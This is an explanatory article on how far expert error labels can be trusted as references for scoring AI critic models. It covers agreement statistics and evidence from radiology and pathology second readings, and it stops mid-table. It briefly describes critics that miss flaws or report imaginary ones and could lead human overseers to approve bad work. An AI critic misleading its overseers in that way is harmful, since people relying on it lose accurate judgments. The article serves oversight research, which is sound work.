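# How reliable are the expert error annotations used to score AI critics?

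## What AI critics are scored against, and how agreement between experts is measured

An AI critic is a model that reads work by a person or another model, such as a proof, a program, a medical answer or a scientific paper, and reports the flaws it finds. Researchers test a critic by giving it work with known flaws and counting how many it reports. Usually, human experts have already marked these flaws, and their marks are the reference labels, the judgments treated as correct when the critic is scored. Experts disagree about what counts as a flaw and where it is, so the score depends partly on which experts made the labels.

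Interest in AI critics grew out of a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers they rate highly. This works only if the raters notice when an answer is wrong. In the OpenAI paper *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues argued that even experienced experts would soon miss such errors, and trained a critic called CriticGPT to point out bugs to them. Research on helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided is called scalable oversight. It relies partly on the hope that finding fault is easier than doing the work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) offers some support for this. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99% across eight models, but a stronger model agreed with 88% to 96% of their verdicts on answers.

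A critic that misses flaws can lead people to approve work they should have rejected, and one that invents flaws can lead them to "correct" work that was sound. CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs more often than human reviewers did. Bad critiques can also harm training. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes using a weaker model's critiques to train a stronger one. Because some critiques mislead, the method discards any that fail to lead the stronger model to a correct revision. Anyone relying on a critic therefore wants to know how many flaws it misses and how often it raises a false alarm.

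### From a marked flaw to a score

In one scoring example from McAleese and colleagues' paper, a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens a file only if the file is inside a folder called /safedir. The function ChatGPT writes checks whether the file's path begins with the text "/safedir". This is a security hole because files in a folder named /safedir2 also pass the check. CriticGPT leaves three comments on the function: one on the path check, one objecting that the function opens files only for reading, and one warning that it prints error messages that could expose internal details.

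Suppose an expert had read the function beforehand and marked a single flaw, the path check. A person (or, more and more often, another model) now compares the critic's comments with the expert's mark and decides which of them describe the same problem. Two numbers follow:

- Recall = labelled flaws that the critic reported ÷ all labelled flaws
- Precision = reports that match a labelled flaw ÷ all the critic's reports

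Recall is 1/1 and precision is 1/3. If a different expert wrote the labels and also counted the leaking error messages as a real flaw, recall would stay at 100% and precision would double to 2/3 for the same critique. A critic that flagged only the path check would have perfect precision and recall under the first expert's labels, but its recall would fall to 50% under the second's.

Benchmarks differ in how they annotate errors and score critics. For *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of mathematical reasoning, experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or declared the whole solution correct. The critic has to give the same answer, so if it names step 5 where the experts marked step 4, it gets no credit for that solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, defines the score as F1, here the harmonic mean of the critic's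 accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The harmonic mean of x and y is 2xy/(x + y), which is closer to the lower of the two, so accuracies of 80% and 40% give an F1 of 53%.

Other scoring rules allow partial credit. *Not Search, But Scan* (2026), a benchmark of errors in academic papers, uses

score = detection × √(location × reasoning) × penalty for unrelated errors.

A critic gets either full credit for detection or none. If it finds the target error and explains it perfectly but scores only 0.25 for location, it keeps half the credit. The penalty is meant to stop critics from listing everything in the hope that something matches, but it could presumably also penalize a critic for reporting a genuine flaw that the annotators overlooked.

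Precision scored against labels is always uncertain, because a report that matches no label may be false or may describe a real flaw that no one had noticed. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers and measured only recall; their best system caught 71.6% of the errors. For evidence about false alarms, they looked at votes from users of a public version, whose most common complaints were false positives and minor nitpicks. In *Counsel* (2026), models flag errors first, and people then check the location and reasoning of each flag. This measures precision fairly directly, but it doesn't count errors that all the models missed.

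When researchers plant errors in a paper on purpose, they know that each labelled flaw exists. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent astrophysics and machine-learning preprints. Three models from different companies voted on whether each review had caught each error. The best systems caught 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The three models voted unanimously in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, which suggests that they were consistent. It is weaker evidence that they were correct, because a human annotator checked the procedure on only one paper. False alarms were harder to count because real papers also contain mistakes that nobody planted. The team ran the reviewers on unaltered copies of the papers, then used models and automatic checks to sort the complaints into confirmed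 issues, false positives and ambiguous cases.

Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs their contractors inserted were more severe and harder for people to catch than bugs that raters had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. But the natural bugs are a biased sample too, because they include only bugs that someone had already noticed.

### What two experts can disagree about

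Two experts reading the same work can differ on whether there is a flaw (existence agreement), where it is (location agreement), what kind of flaw it is, and whether it matters. In the file-opening function, for example, two programmers might both see the security hole, but one might mark the line that builds the path and the other the line that compares it. One might describe the problem as careless text matching, the other as a failure to handle symbolic links, which are files that redirect to somewhere else. The complaint about read-only access is true, but many reviewers would call it a nitpick because the user never asked to write to the file.

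Agreement is easier to reach on some of these than on others. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques on several points and found markedly higher agreement on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it contained nitpicks or left out anything serious. This evidence is indirect because the contractors were judging critiques rather than code, but it fits the common experience that it is harder to agree on how serious a problem is than on whether it exists.

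Disagreement is also different from error. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use the standard terms "reliability" for agreement between raters and "validity" for agreement between a rater and a gold standard. If two experts disagree about whether a program ever stops, one of them is wrong, but they may also agree and both be wrong, which no agreement statistic can detect. Often nobody can tell who is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, set aside 97 of 319 medical questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the official answer. The cause could have been a mistake by the clinicians, an error in the answer key, or a difference between British and American practice.

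Most annotation records also don't distinguish missed flaws from disputed ones. When one expert flags a step and the other passes it, the second expert may have overlooked the flaw or may have considered it and decided it was fine. Showing the second expert the flag separates misses, which the expert then admits, from disputes, where the expert still rejects the flag. Extra time and extra readers reduce misses, but they may do little for disputes, which need a clearer rule or a new fact.

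Raters seem to miss errors often. OpenAI's contractors re-examined answers that an earlier rater had called flawless, this time with a critique alleging a problem. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters judged "flawless" answers about as harshly only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers in the first group, and a persuasive critique can lead a rater to accept a problem that does not exist.

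### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose two experts each read N items and either flag or pass every one. Let a be the number that both flag, d the number that only one of them flags, and c the number that both pass. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, set out the usual measures, which in this notation are:

- Percent agreement: Po = (a + c) / N
- Kappa: κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)
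- Positive agreement: 2a / (2a + d)

Pe is the agreement expected by chance. If one expert flags a share p of the items and the other independently flags a share q, then Pe = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

Here is an invented case in which experts A and B read 200 steps of mathematical reasoning, most of them sound.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
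|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **A passes** | 12 | 176 | 188 |
| **Total** | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The two experts agree on 180 of 200 steps, or 90%. But A flags 6% of steps and B flags 8%, so two people flagging at random at those rates would agree on 0.06 × 0.08 + 0.94 × 0.92, or about 87%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. Positive agreement is the share of the experts' 28 flags that fall on a step the other expert also flagged, which is 8/28, or 29%. The stricter Jaccard coefficient, a / (a + d), counts steps instead of flags and gives 4/24, or 17%. If flaws were common, with 90 steps flagged by both experts, 90 passed by both and 10 flagged by each expert alone, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80 and positive agreement 90%.

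Positive agreement matters most for critics because it equals F1, as Vanbelle and colleagues note. (This is the ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which differs from the ProcessBench version.) If expert B is scored as a critic against A's flags, B's recall is 4/12, or 33%, and precision is 4/16, or 25%, so F1 is 29%. B might still be as good a mathematician as A. The 176 steps that both experts passed account for most of the 90% overall agreement but do not affect F1.

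Real data can look much like the invented table. Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, had six clinicians label 100 X-rays for findings outside the lungs, such as fractures and enlarged hearts. Agreement on absent findings averaged 0.97. Positive agreement averaged 0.25, ranging from 0.81 for air trapped under the skin to zero for several labels that the clinicians hardly ever used. Pehrson and colleagues nonetheless described overall agreement as almost perfect, based on a "free-marginal" kappa of 0.87. This version of kappa sets chance agreement on a yes-or-no label at 50% however rare the finding is. The invented table would score 0.80 by that formula instead of 0.23.

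Statisticians have argued for decades over which kind of kappa is misleading. Shankar and Bangdiwala give an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases, but the ordinary kappa is −0.05, worse than chance, because all 90 fall in the same category. They treat this as a defect of kappa and recommend an alternative that stays close to the raw percentage. The choice of coefficient can change how reliable a study's ratings appear. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 91.2% of 1,170 decisions. Kappa was 0.63, while another coefficient, AC1, was 0.885 for the same decisions. The dispute matters less for scoring critics than it may seem, because positive agreement can be reported alongside whichever coefficient is used.

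Benchmark papers often report Krippendorff's alpha instead, because it works with any number of annotators and with missing data. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) gives the formula as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. For two experts and a yes-or-no label, alpha differs from kappa in that it assumes both experts flag at the same average rate and includes a small correction for sample size. Alpha is also 0.23 for the invented table.

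None of these figures separates disagreement about whether an error exists from disagreement about where it is, unless a match is carefully defined. For marked passages of text, James describes a common approach that treats one annotator's marks as the truth and computes F1 for the other's, counting only exact matches. Suppose that for 6 of the 8 steps that only A flagged, B saw the same flaw but marked it one step later. Exact matching counts each of these as two disagreements. If a neighbouring step counts as a match, positive agreement in the table rises from 29% to 20/28, or 71%.

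### The same expert at a later date

Experts also disagree with themselves. Pehrson and colleagues had their six clinicians label the same X-rays again after at least three weeks, and the clinicians' positive agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.38. That is only somewhat higher than the 0.25 between clinicians, which suggests that much of the apparent disagreement between clinicians comes from each one labeling inconsistently over time.

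Research on language data rarely checks whether annotators agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported this. In their own experiment, 16 crowdworkers repeated four labelling tasks after two weeks and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time, against 66.7% agreement between different workers. The workers were not experts, and earlier annotators had disagreed on the items, so the figures probably overstate the problem for easier material. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would show whether annotators disagree because they hold different views, in which case each should repeat their own answers, or because the item is ambiguous or difficult, in which case their own answers should vary too. The idea is plausible, but their experiment did not confirm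 it. Two researchers sorted the items by hand into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they barely agreed with each other, and their final labels did not match what the agreement measures predicted.

### Why look at medicine

Medicine has studied these questions for far longer than AI research has. The specialists who read scans and slides have years of training, hospitals routinely have a second specialist re-read them, and surgery, a biopsy or the later course of the disease sometimes shows who was right. Annotation work rarely has that last check, and the expert's label is often the only standard available. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Pehrson and colleagues' clinicians chose from a fixed list of labels, whereas someone reviewing a proof or a paper has to explain the objection and decide how much of the work it affects. Much of the difficulty in radiology is seeing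 a faint shape, while a reviewer's is more often following an argument. Later checks in medicine are also selective, because doctors seldom biopsy a patient whose scan looked normal to everyone. Some AI-written work allows a firmer test than medicine can offer. For example, a programmer who doubts that a bug is real can run the code.

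## Second readings in routine radiology and pathology

In double reading, two specialists interpret the same scan or tissue slide as part of a hospital's normal work or a quality check. A second opinion usually comes later, for example when a patient moves to a larger hospital and a more specialised radiologist re-reads the scans. Researchers who compare the two reports usually publish a discrepancy rate, the share of re-read cases in which the second reading differed from the first by more than some threshold.

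Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology*, reviewed 46 studies, excluding those limited to mammography, mass screening or trainees' reports. Clinically significant discrepancies occurred in 0.4% to 22% of cases, and minor discrepancies were much more common. The studies defined "significant" so differently that Geijer and Geijer did not try to pool the figures. Some results in their table are arguably higher than 22%. For example, specialists who re-read the scans of 136 patients with head and neck cancer changed the interpretation in 41% of cases.

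### Why the rates differ so much

The lowest figure comes from Jordan and colleagues (2006), whose neuroradiologists (specialists in scans of the brain and spine) reviewed the reports on 1,081 emergency head CTs and found four clinically significant errors. The highest comes from Eakins, Ellis and colleagues (2012). *Second Opinion Interpretations by Specialty Radiologists at a Pediatric Hospital* compared 773 reports from other hospitals with readings by specialists at a children's hospital in Nashville and found major disagreements in 22%. Soffa's and Siegle's checks on general radiology, Lauritzen's two studies of CT, and Briggs's study of specialist opinions on brain and spine scans fall between these two. The figures below come from Geijer and Geijer, except for the details on Eakins's hospital.

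| Study | What the second radiologist re-read | Second reader | Discrepancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 1,081 emergency head CTs | Neuroradiologist | 0.4% |
| Soffa | 3,763 ordinary X-ray examinations | Another radiologist, reading independently | 3% |
| Siegle | 11,094 examinations of many kinds from six departments | Quality-control team | 4.4% |
| Lauritzen (chest) | 1,023 CTs chosen by the first reader | Colleague | 9% |
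| Briggs | 506 CT and MRI scans sent for an opinion | Neuroradiologist | 13% |
| Lauritzen (abdomen) | 1,071 CTs chosen by the first reader | Colleague | 14% |
| Eakins | 773 children's scans, at a doctor's request | Children's specialist | 22% |

Much of the spread seems to come from which cases reach a second reader. In both of Lauritzen's studies, the first radiologist decided which scans a colleague should check, and probably picked the harder ones. Briggs's study, *The role of specialist neuroradiology second opinion reporting* (2008), also used selected cases. According to its abstract, neurologists requested most of the second opinions, and neurosurgeons or the original radiologist requested most of the rest. Jordan and Briggs both used neuroradiologists as second readers, yet Briggs's rate is about 30 times as high. The scans also differed, since Briggs included MRI, but doctors who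 ask for a second opinion usually have some reason to doubt the first.

A recent Dutch study avoided this kind of selection. Lijnen, Vierling and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical impact of routine second‑opinion reading of [¹⁸F]FDG‑PET/CT*, looked at 600 consecutive patients with bladder cancer whose scans came from 45 hospitals. Two cancer centres routinely re-read every such scan, and the second reading changed the stage of the cancer in a clinically meaningful way in 5.5% of patients. Earlier studies of this type of scan reported rates between 2% and 19%, and Lijnen and colleagues think many of them overestimated the effect because they looked at requested reviews. Better scanners and more practice may also have lowered the rate, which fell at the larger centre from 8.4% in 2015–2020 to 3.3% in 2021–2024.

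More specialised second readers also tend to find more discrepancies. The cleanest comparison in Geijer and Geijer's review is by Bell and Patel, who looked at 1,303 body CTs that non-specialists had reported after hours. Radiologists who belonged primarily to the abdominal imaging division recorded major discrepancies in 4.4% of the cases they reviewed, compared with 2.0% for radiologists with a secondary attachment to the division. Some of the extra discrepancies are presumably real errors that only a specialist would notice. But as Geijer and Geijer point out, the second reader in such studies is usually also the standard of truth. Each change then counts as a correction, even if it only reflects the specialist's preferences about what belongs in a report.

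The threshold for counting a discrepancy can matter even more. In one study of 512 trauma CTs in the review, second readers disagreed with 30% of the reports, but this changed the patient's care in only 2.3% of cases. The share of discrepancies that affected care also differed widely between two American trauma centres. *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams* (Crone, VanZant and colleagues, 2025) found some discrepancy in 75 of 301 examinations, and 26 of the 75 altered the patient's treatment or led to further tests. At the University of Washington, more than 90% of discrepancies led to a change in care or follow-up, according to Radiology Business' *Emergency overreads change care for 92% of patients with discrepant outside reports*. The most likely explanation is that the Washington team did not count many of the small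 differences that Crone and colleagues recorded as minor.

Radiologists also differ in how readily they call something a discrepancy. In RADPEER, an American peer-review scheme, a radiologist scores a colleague's earlier report, and a score of 2 or above means that the two disagree. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot in which reviewers gave such scores to 0.7% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 4.4% in other studies using the scheme. It also cites earlier findings that individual radiologists within one institution gave a score of 2 in 0% to 7.3% of their reviews. A low discrepancy rate may therefore come from accurate first reports or from lenient reviewers. Other studies have measured agreement on the grading itself. In *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology*, two consultants who graded the differences between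 first and second reports had a kappa of 0.93. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, on scans for a bone marrow cancer, the equivalent figure was 0.67.

### When neither radiologist sees the other's report

In Lijnen's and Crone's studies, the second radiologist could look at the first report. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015) withheld it in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, a study at a hospital in Montreal. They put 119 scans back into the department's workload as if they were new. The eight neuroradiologists who took part knew that a study was under way but could not tell which patients were in it. Guérin then compared each pair of reports, expecting discrepancies in about 5% of the pairs.

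The radiologists agreed well on whether a scan showed anything clinically relevant, with a kappa of 0.86, but their reports matched on the relevant findings in only 75.6% of cases. In 15.1%, one report left out or contradicted a finding in the other. In another 9.2%, both reports described the same finding but differed on its location or severity. These 11 pairs, of the 29 that didn't match, would count as agreement if the only question were whether the finding was present. Agreement was worse on incidental findings, which are unrelated to the reason for the scan, such as an old stroke or chronic sinusitis. In 29.4% of cases, one report left out or contradicted an incidental finding in the other.

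Guérin and colleagues list the 18 pairs that made up the 15.1%. In five of them, one report described something the other did not mention, such as shrinkage of the brain in a patient with memory loss. The radiologist who left it out may have overlooked it or thought it too ordinary to report. In most of the other pairs, the reports contradicted each other, often about change over time. For example, one reader thought a tumour was stable and the other thought it had grown. These look more like disputes than misses, though a radiologist who calls a tumour stable may have failed to see the new growth.

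In a similar setting, Babiarz and Yousem had neuroradiologists re-read 1,000 cases from their own institution and found clinically significant discrepancies in only 2%. Guérin and colleagues think blinding is the main reason for the difference. They also suggest that reviewers in a quality audit may be charitable towards colleagues, whereas the Montreal study was not meant to assign blame. Another reason is that the Montreal team classified reports by content rather than consequence, and most of the differences they found had no effect on treatment. Nearly 30% of the Montreal patients came from a brain cancer clinic, and their scans may have been harder to read, but the rates were similar for the other patients.

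Guérin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which major discrepancies averaged 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when they didn't. This suggests that knowing the first report may reduce disagreement, but the confidence interval for the higher figure runs from 4.4% to 29.4%, and the two figures come from different studies rather than from the same scans read both ways. Blinding doesn't guarantee a high rate. Soffa's radiologists read independently and had significant disagreements in only 3% of cases, perhaps because the material was mostly easy or the threshold was high.

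Some of the disagreement in blind readings arises because radiologists disagree with their own earlier readings. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal CTs without seeing the original reports, half of which were their own and half other people's. They had major disagreements with 26% of the other people's reports and 32% of their own. The sample is too small to read much into the difference, but, as in Pehrson's study of chest X-rays, the readers were not much more consistent with themselves than with their colleagues.

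### Who was right

When later evidence settles a disagreement, the second opinion is usually the more accurate one. In a 2010 neuroradiology study by Zan and colleagues, second readings differed from the first in a clinically important way in 7.7% of cases, and were more accurate in 84% of those with a reference standard. Secondary accounts differ on the study's size. Geijer and Geijer give 4,534 cases, while *Specialized second-opinion radiology review of PET/CT examinations* (Sawan, Rebeiz and colleagues, 2017) gives 7,465. The smaller number may include only scans that arrived with a report to compare. At Eakins's hospital, about a third of re-read scans had no such report.

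Other studies give similar figures. In the musculoskeletal study, specialists were more accurate than the original report in 82.0% of examinations with pathological confirmation. For head and neck cancer, *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that surgery confirmed the second opinion in 93% of surgical cases. Later evidence was available for 25 of Lijnen's 33 discrepancies and supported the second reading in 20. Crone and colleagues cite a pooled estimate, from a 2018 meta-analysis by Rosenkrantz and colleagues, that the second reading is the more accurate about 90.5% of the time. Yee's *Second image interpretations change patient management* reports that the same meta-analysis found discrepancy rates from 19.7% for trauma scans to 43.8% for body scans.

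These percentages do not measure the accuracy of specialists in general. For Eakins's 90%, the team drew 100 cases at random from the major disagreements, half of them brain and spine scans and half body scans. They dropped four cases for lack of proof and another four in which neither report matched the final diagnosis. The second reading was more accurate in 83 of the remaining 92. Including the four cases that both radiologists got wrong lowers the figure to 83 of 96, or 86%. Because every case came from the major disagreements, the check could not detect mistakes in scans on which the two reports agreed.

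Second readers also had advantages unrelated to skill. They could often see the first report and knew more about the patient, and sometimes the illness had developed further. Knowing how a case turned out strongly affects what people see. Brady cites a study of old mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer, in which radiologists found signs of cancer in 41% when they re-read them blind and in 75% when they knew the later findings. Brady therefore prefers "discrepancy" to "error" for many of these cases, since a competent radiologist with the original information might reasonably have written the original report.

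Second opinions look less reliable in Sawan's study of lymphoma scans. The cancer centre's second-opinion reports agreed with the final staging in 56 of 72 cases, and the outside reports agreed with it in 40. A group of doctors had based that staging on all the clinical, pathological and imaging evidence. Sawan and colleagues noted a discrepancy between the two reports in 32 cases, and the second opinion was right in only 18 of them. These numbers suggest that the outside report was right in about two of the other 14 cases, and that both reports were wrong in about 12. This estimate is rough because elsewhere the paper counts 26 disagreements about stage, not 32. So when two experts disagree, choosing the more reliable expert's reading may still give the wrong label.

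In one patient from the same study, both radiologists saw a bright spot in the neck but disagreed about its location. The outside radiologist reported it as a diseased lymph node, which, together with disease in the pelvis, meant stage 3 lymphoma. The second radiologist placed it in the thyroid gland, where it was a harmless nodule, and the patient's stage dropped to 1.

Second readers also miss findings and can add false ones. In Eurin's study of whole-body trauma CTs from 177 patients, a second reader who did not know the initial findings found 157 injuries that the first had missed, most of them minor, in 85 patients. The second reader missed injuries in 14 patients. In a study of CT scans for bowel cancer by Murphy and colleagues, also in Geijer and Geijer's review, double reading increased the number of cancers found from 11 to 12 and the number of false alarms from five to ten, compared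 with a single reading.

A second reader may also differ from the first without claiming to know the answer. Weinfurtner, Mallory and Bermudez (2022), in *Repeat Breast Ultrasound Demonstrates Utility with Added Cancer Detection*, counted discrepancies in 108 of 400 patients at a cancer centre. In 70 of these, the specialist wanted another ultrasound to see a breast lesion more clearly. The repeat scans led to 27 recommendations for a biopsy in the breast or armpit, and nine of those biopsies found cancer. The other recommendations were not necessarily mistakes, because a biopsy is meant to check a suspicion. Reviewers of AI-written work face a similar choice when a step looks doubtful. If the only labels are "flaw" and "no flaw", two reviewers with the same doubt can easily choose different ones.

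### Pathology

Hospitals often ask for a transferred patient's tissue slides as well as the scans, so that their own pathologists can review them. The head and neck study cites discrepancy rates of 7% to 66% for expert second opinions in pathology, including changes from benign to malignant and the reverse. That range is at least as wide as the one in radiology, probably for some of the same reasons, such as which cases are chosen and what counts as a change. Rates can vary less within a single disease. Sawan and colleagues report that when specialists at their cancer centre reviewed lymphoma slides from outside, they changed the diagnosis in 17.8% of patients in 2001 and 16.4% in 2006. Experiments in which panels of pathologists all read the same breast biopsies show more clearly how much individuals differ.

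Researchers often use a pathologist's diagnosis to decide which radiologist was right, so errors in pathology also affect the radiology studies. If a second pathologist would change one diagnosis in six, as with the lymphoma slides, some of those decisions are questionable. The pathologist's diagnosis is probably more reliable for a large tumour that a surgeon has removed than for a borderline slide. Other reference standards are also fallible. Brady notes that studies of bowel X-rays compared radiologists with colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, and that colonoscopy also has errors.

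### From discrepant cases to disputed flaws

Radiologists' discrepancy rates are percentages of all cases, many of which may contain nothing to disagree about. Scoring an AI critic depends on the flaws that at least one expert marked, so a discrepancy rate of only 3% or 4% doesn't show that the labels are nearly perfect for that purpose.

Jordan reported four significant errors in 1,081 head CTs, a discrepancy rate of 0.4%. That rate doesn't show what share of the serious abnormalities the first radiologist found. If all four errors were missed abnormalities, the first radiologist could have found 99% of the abnormal scans (if there were 400) or only half (if there were eight).

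The same goes for positive agreement, which counts only findings that at least one reader flagged. Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 scans and differ over a single finding in each of 50 scans, a discrepancy rate of 5%. If they also flagged 200 findings in common, positive agreement is 400/450, or 89%. If they had only 20 in common, it is 40/90, or 44%. Converting a discrepancy rate into a measure useful for scoring critics therefore requires the number of findings that both readers reported, which studies of routine second readings often omit.

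The rate of disagreement per case also depends on how much each case contains. Crone and colleagues found major discrepancies in 8.6% of examinations but in 18.5% of patients, because most patients had more than one examination. Eakins and colleagues counted a scan with both major and minor disagreements once, as a major one. Longer pieces of work give experts more chances to differ. If two reviewers have a 2% chance of disagreeing on each step of a proof, independently of the other steps, they will disagree somewhere in a 20-step proof about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). Reading each step just as carefully, they will disagree somewhere in a 100-step proof about 87% of the time.

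Non-blind reading probably lowers the count further. Suppose two equally good radiologists each overlook some findings but would accept any genuine finding the other pointed out. If they read blind, a finding that only one of them misses shows up as a discrepancy. If the second reader has the first report, they see the findings they would have missed, so only the first reader's misses show up as discrepancies, which are about half the total.

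Anchoring can further reduce the disagreement rate if the second reader accepts a doubtful finding or stops searching once the report seems complete. Brady cites a classification of 1,269 radiology errors in which 6% came from uncritical reliance on an earlier report. Selection and specialisation raise the rate, so a high one such as Eakins's may still exceed the rate for two similar radiologists reading ordinary cases.

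The same loss can occur in annotation. If a benchmark's second expert checks the first expert's marks instead of starting from a clean copy, their agreement will look better than if they had worked separately. The check may improve the labels, since the second expert can remove false alarms and add missed flaws, but it gives little idea of how many flaws a third expert would add.

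## Panels of specialists reading the same cases

Studies of routine second readings are hard to compare because the cases, the second readers and their access to the first report all vary. Researchers can avoid much of this variation by giving many specialists the same cases and asking each to work alone. Studies that did this with pathologists and breast biopsies mainly show how often experts agree that something is wrong and how serious it is. Those with radiologists and lung scans also show whether experts mark the same spot.

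### Breast biopsies

Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, recruited 115 pathologists in eight American states who read breast biopsies in their normal work. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240, one slide per biopsy, which gave 6,900 readings. The diagnoses on their form fell into four categories: benign without atypia, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Three internationally recognised breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by reading all 240 slides separately and then settling their differences over four full-day meetings.

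The 115 pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of readings, but the rate varied greatly between categories. The last column of the table shows how often the panel members' own first readings matched the diagnosis they later agreed on.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists agreed | Chose something more serious | Chose something less serious | Panel members' first readings agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
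| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

Atypia lies in the middle of the scale, so a pathologist can rate it too high or too low, whereas a benign slide can only be rated too high. That can't fully explain the lower agreement on atypia, because DCIS also lies in the middle and agreement on it was 84%. The bigger problem is probably that the features of breast tissue change gradually from benign to malignant, with no obvious break between ordinary overgrowth and atypia. Some of the disagreement was only about severity, since in 17% of readings the pathologist chose something more serious than atypia and so still considered the slide abnormal. But in 35% of readings, the pathologist called the panel's atypia cases benign, so pathologists recognized that something was wrong only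 about two-thirds of the time.

Other studies show the same pattern. *Lost in digitization*, a review of research on reading slides on a screen, describes a breast study in which concordance was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia. It also describes a skin study by Nielsen and colleagues, in which average concordance was 72.4% with a microscope and 69.6% on a screen. Problems with the on-screen readings were mainly in premalignant changes, which again fall between harmless and cancerous.

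Much of the disagreement about atypia seems to come from individual pathologists who would not give the same diagnosis twice. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites figures showing that pathologists who re-read biopsies after six months agreed with their own first diagnosis on 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of DCIS cases and 53% of atypia cases. These rates are very close to those at which Elmore's pathologists agreed with the panel. The abdominal radiologists at Massachusetts General Hospital were also no more consistent with themselves than with their colleagues.

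Choosing better pathologists would help only a little. Those who read at least 20 breast cases a week agreed with the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. The 27 who had specialist training or whom colleagues considered breast experts agreed with it 79% of the time, compared with 74% for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance.

The pathologists had some idea of which readings were doubtful. They matched the panel 63% of the time when they said they would want a second opinion, and 82% of the time when they said they would not. An annotation team could use such answers to decide which items need another reader, but it would miss many mismatches. About 47% of them came from the much larger group of readings for which the pathologist wanted no second opinion.

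The overall agreement rate of 75.3% caused an outcry. CLP's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* describes pathologists' concern that the study seemed to suggest that nearly a quarter of breast biopsy readings might be wrong. The rate understates agreement on ordinary biopsies because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases. Atypia made up 30% of their set but makes up only 4% to 10% of ordinary breast biopsies, while nearly a quarter of ordinary biopsies show invasive cancer. With a more ordinary mix of 58% benign, 7% atypia, 10% DCIS and 25% invasive cancer, the rates in the table would give an overall agreement of about 86%. The share of DCIS is a guess, but it hardly affects the estimate because agreement on DCIS was close to agreement on benign slides. The true figure may be higher still, since the set also contained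 extra biopsies from women with dense breasts, on which the pathologists agreed slightly less often.

An overall agreement rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the researchers include. Likewise, if a benchmark's builders select hard problems, or solutions with subtle errors, their annotators will probably agree less often than they would on ordinary work, even if they are just as careful.

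### Four radiologists marking the same scans

Each pathologist in Elmore's study gave one diagnosis per slide, so two could agree on atypia while looking at different parts of the tissue. LIDC-IDRI is a public database for developing software that finds lung nodules, which are small spots in the lung, some of which are cancers. The radiologists who annotated it had to mark locations.

In *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (Armato, McLennan and colleagues, 2011), four chest radiologists from a group of twelve read each of 1,018 CT scans in two rounds. In the first, blinded round, each worked alone and marked nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules that were not clearly benign, and other abnormalities of at least 3 mm. They outlined each nodule of at least 3 mm and put a single point on everything else. In the second, unblinded round,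 each saw all four sets of marks, without their colleagues' names, and could add, delete or change their own, but they did not have to reach a consensus.

The database contains only the marks from the second round, but *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* (Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues, 2007) compared the two rounds for the first 30 scans. *Data Analysis of the Lung Imaging Database Consortium* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) later counted the second-round marks on all 1,018 scans. The table shows how many radiologists marked each nodule of at least 3 mm.

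| Marked by | First 30 scans, blinded | First 30 scans, unblinded | All 1,018 scans, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
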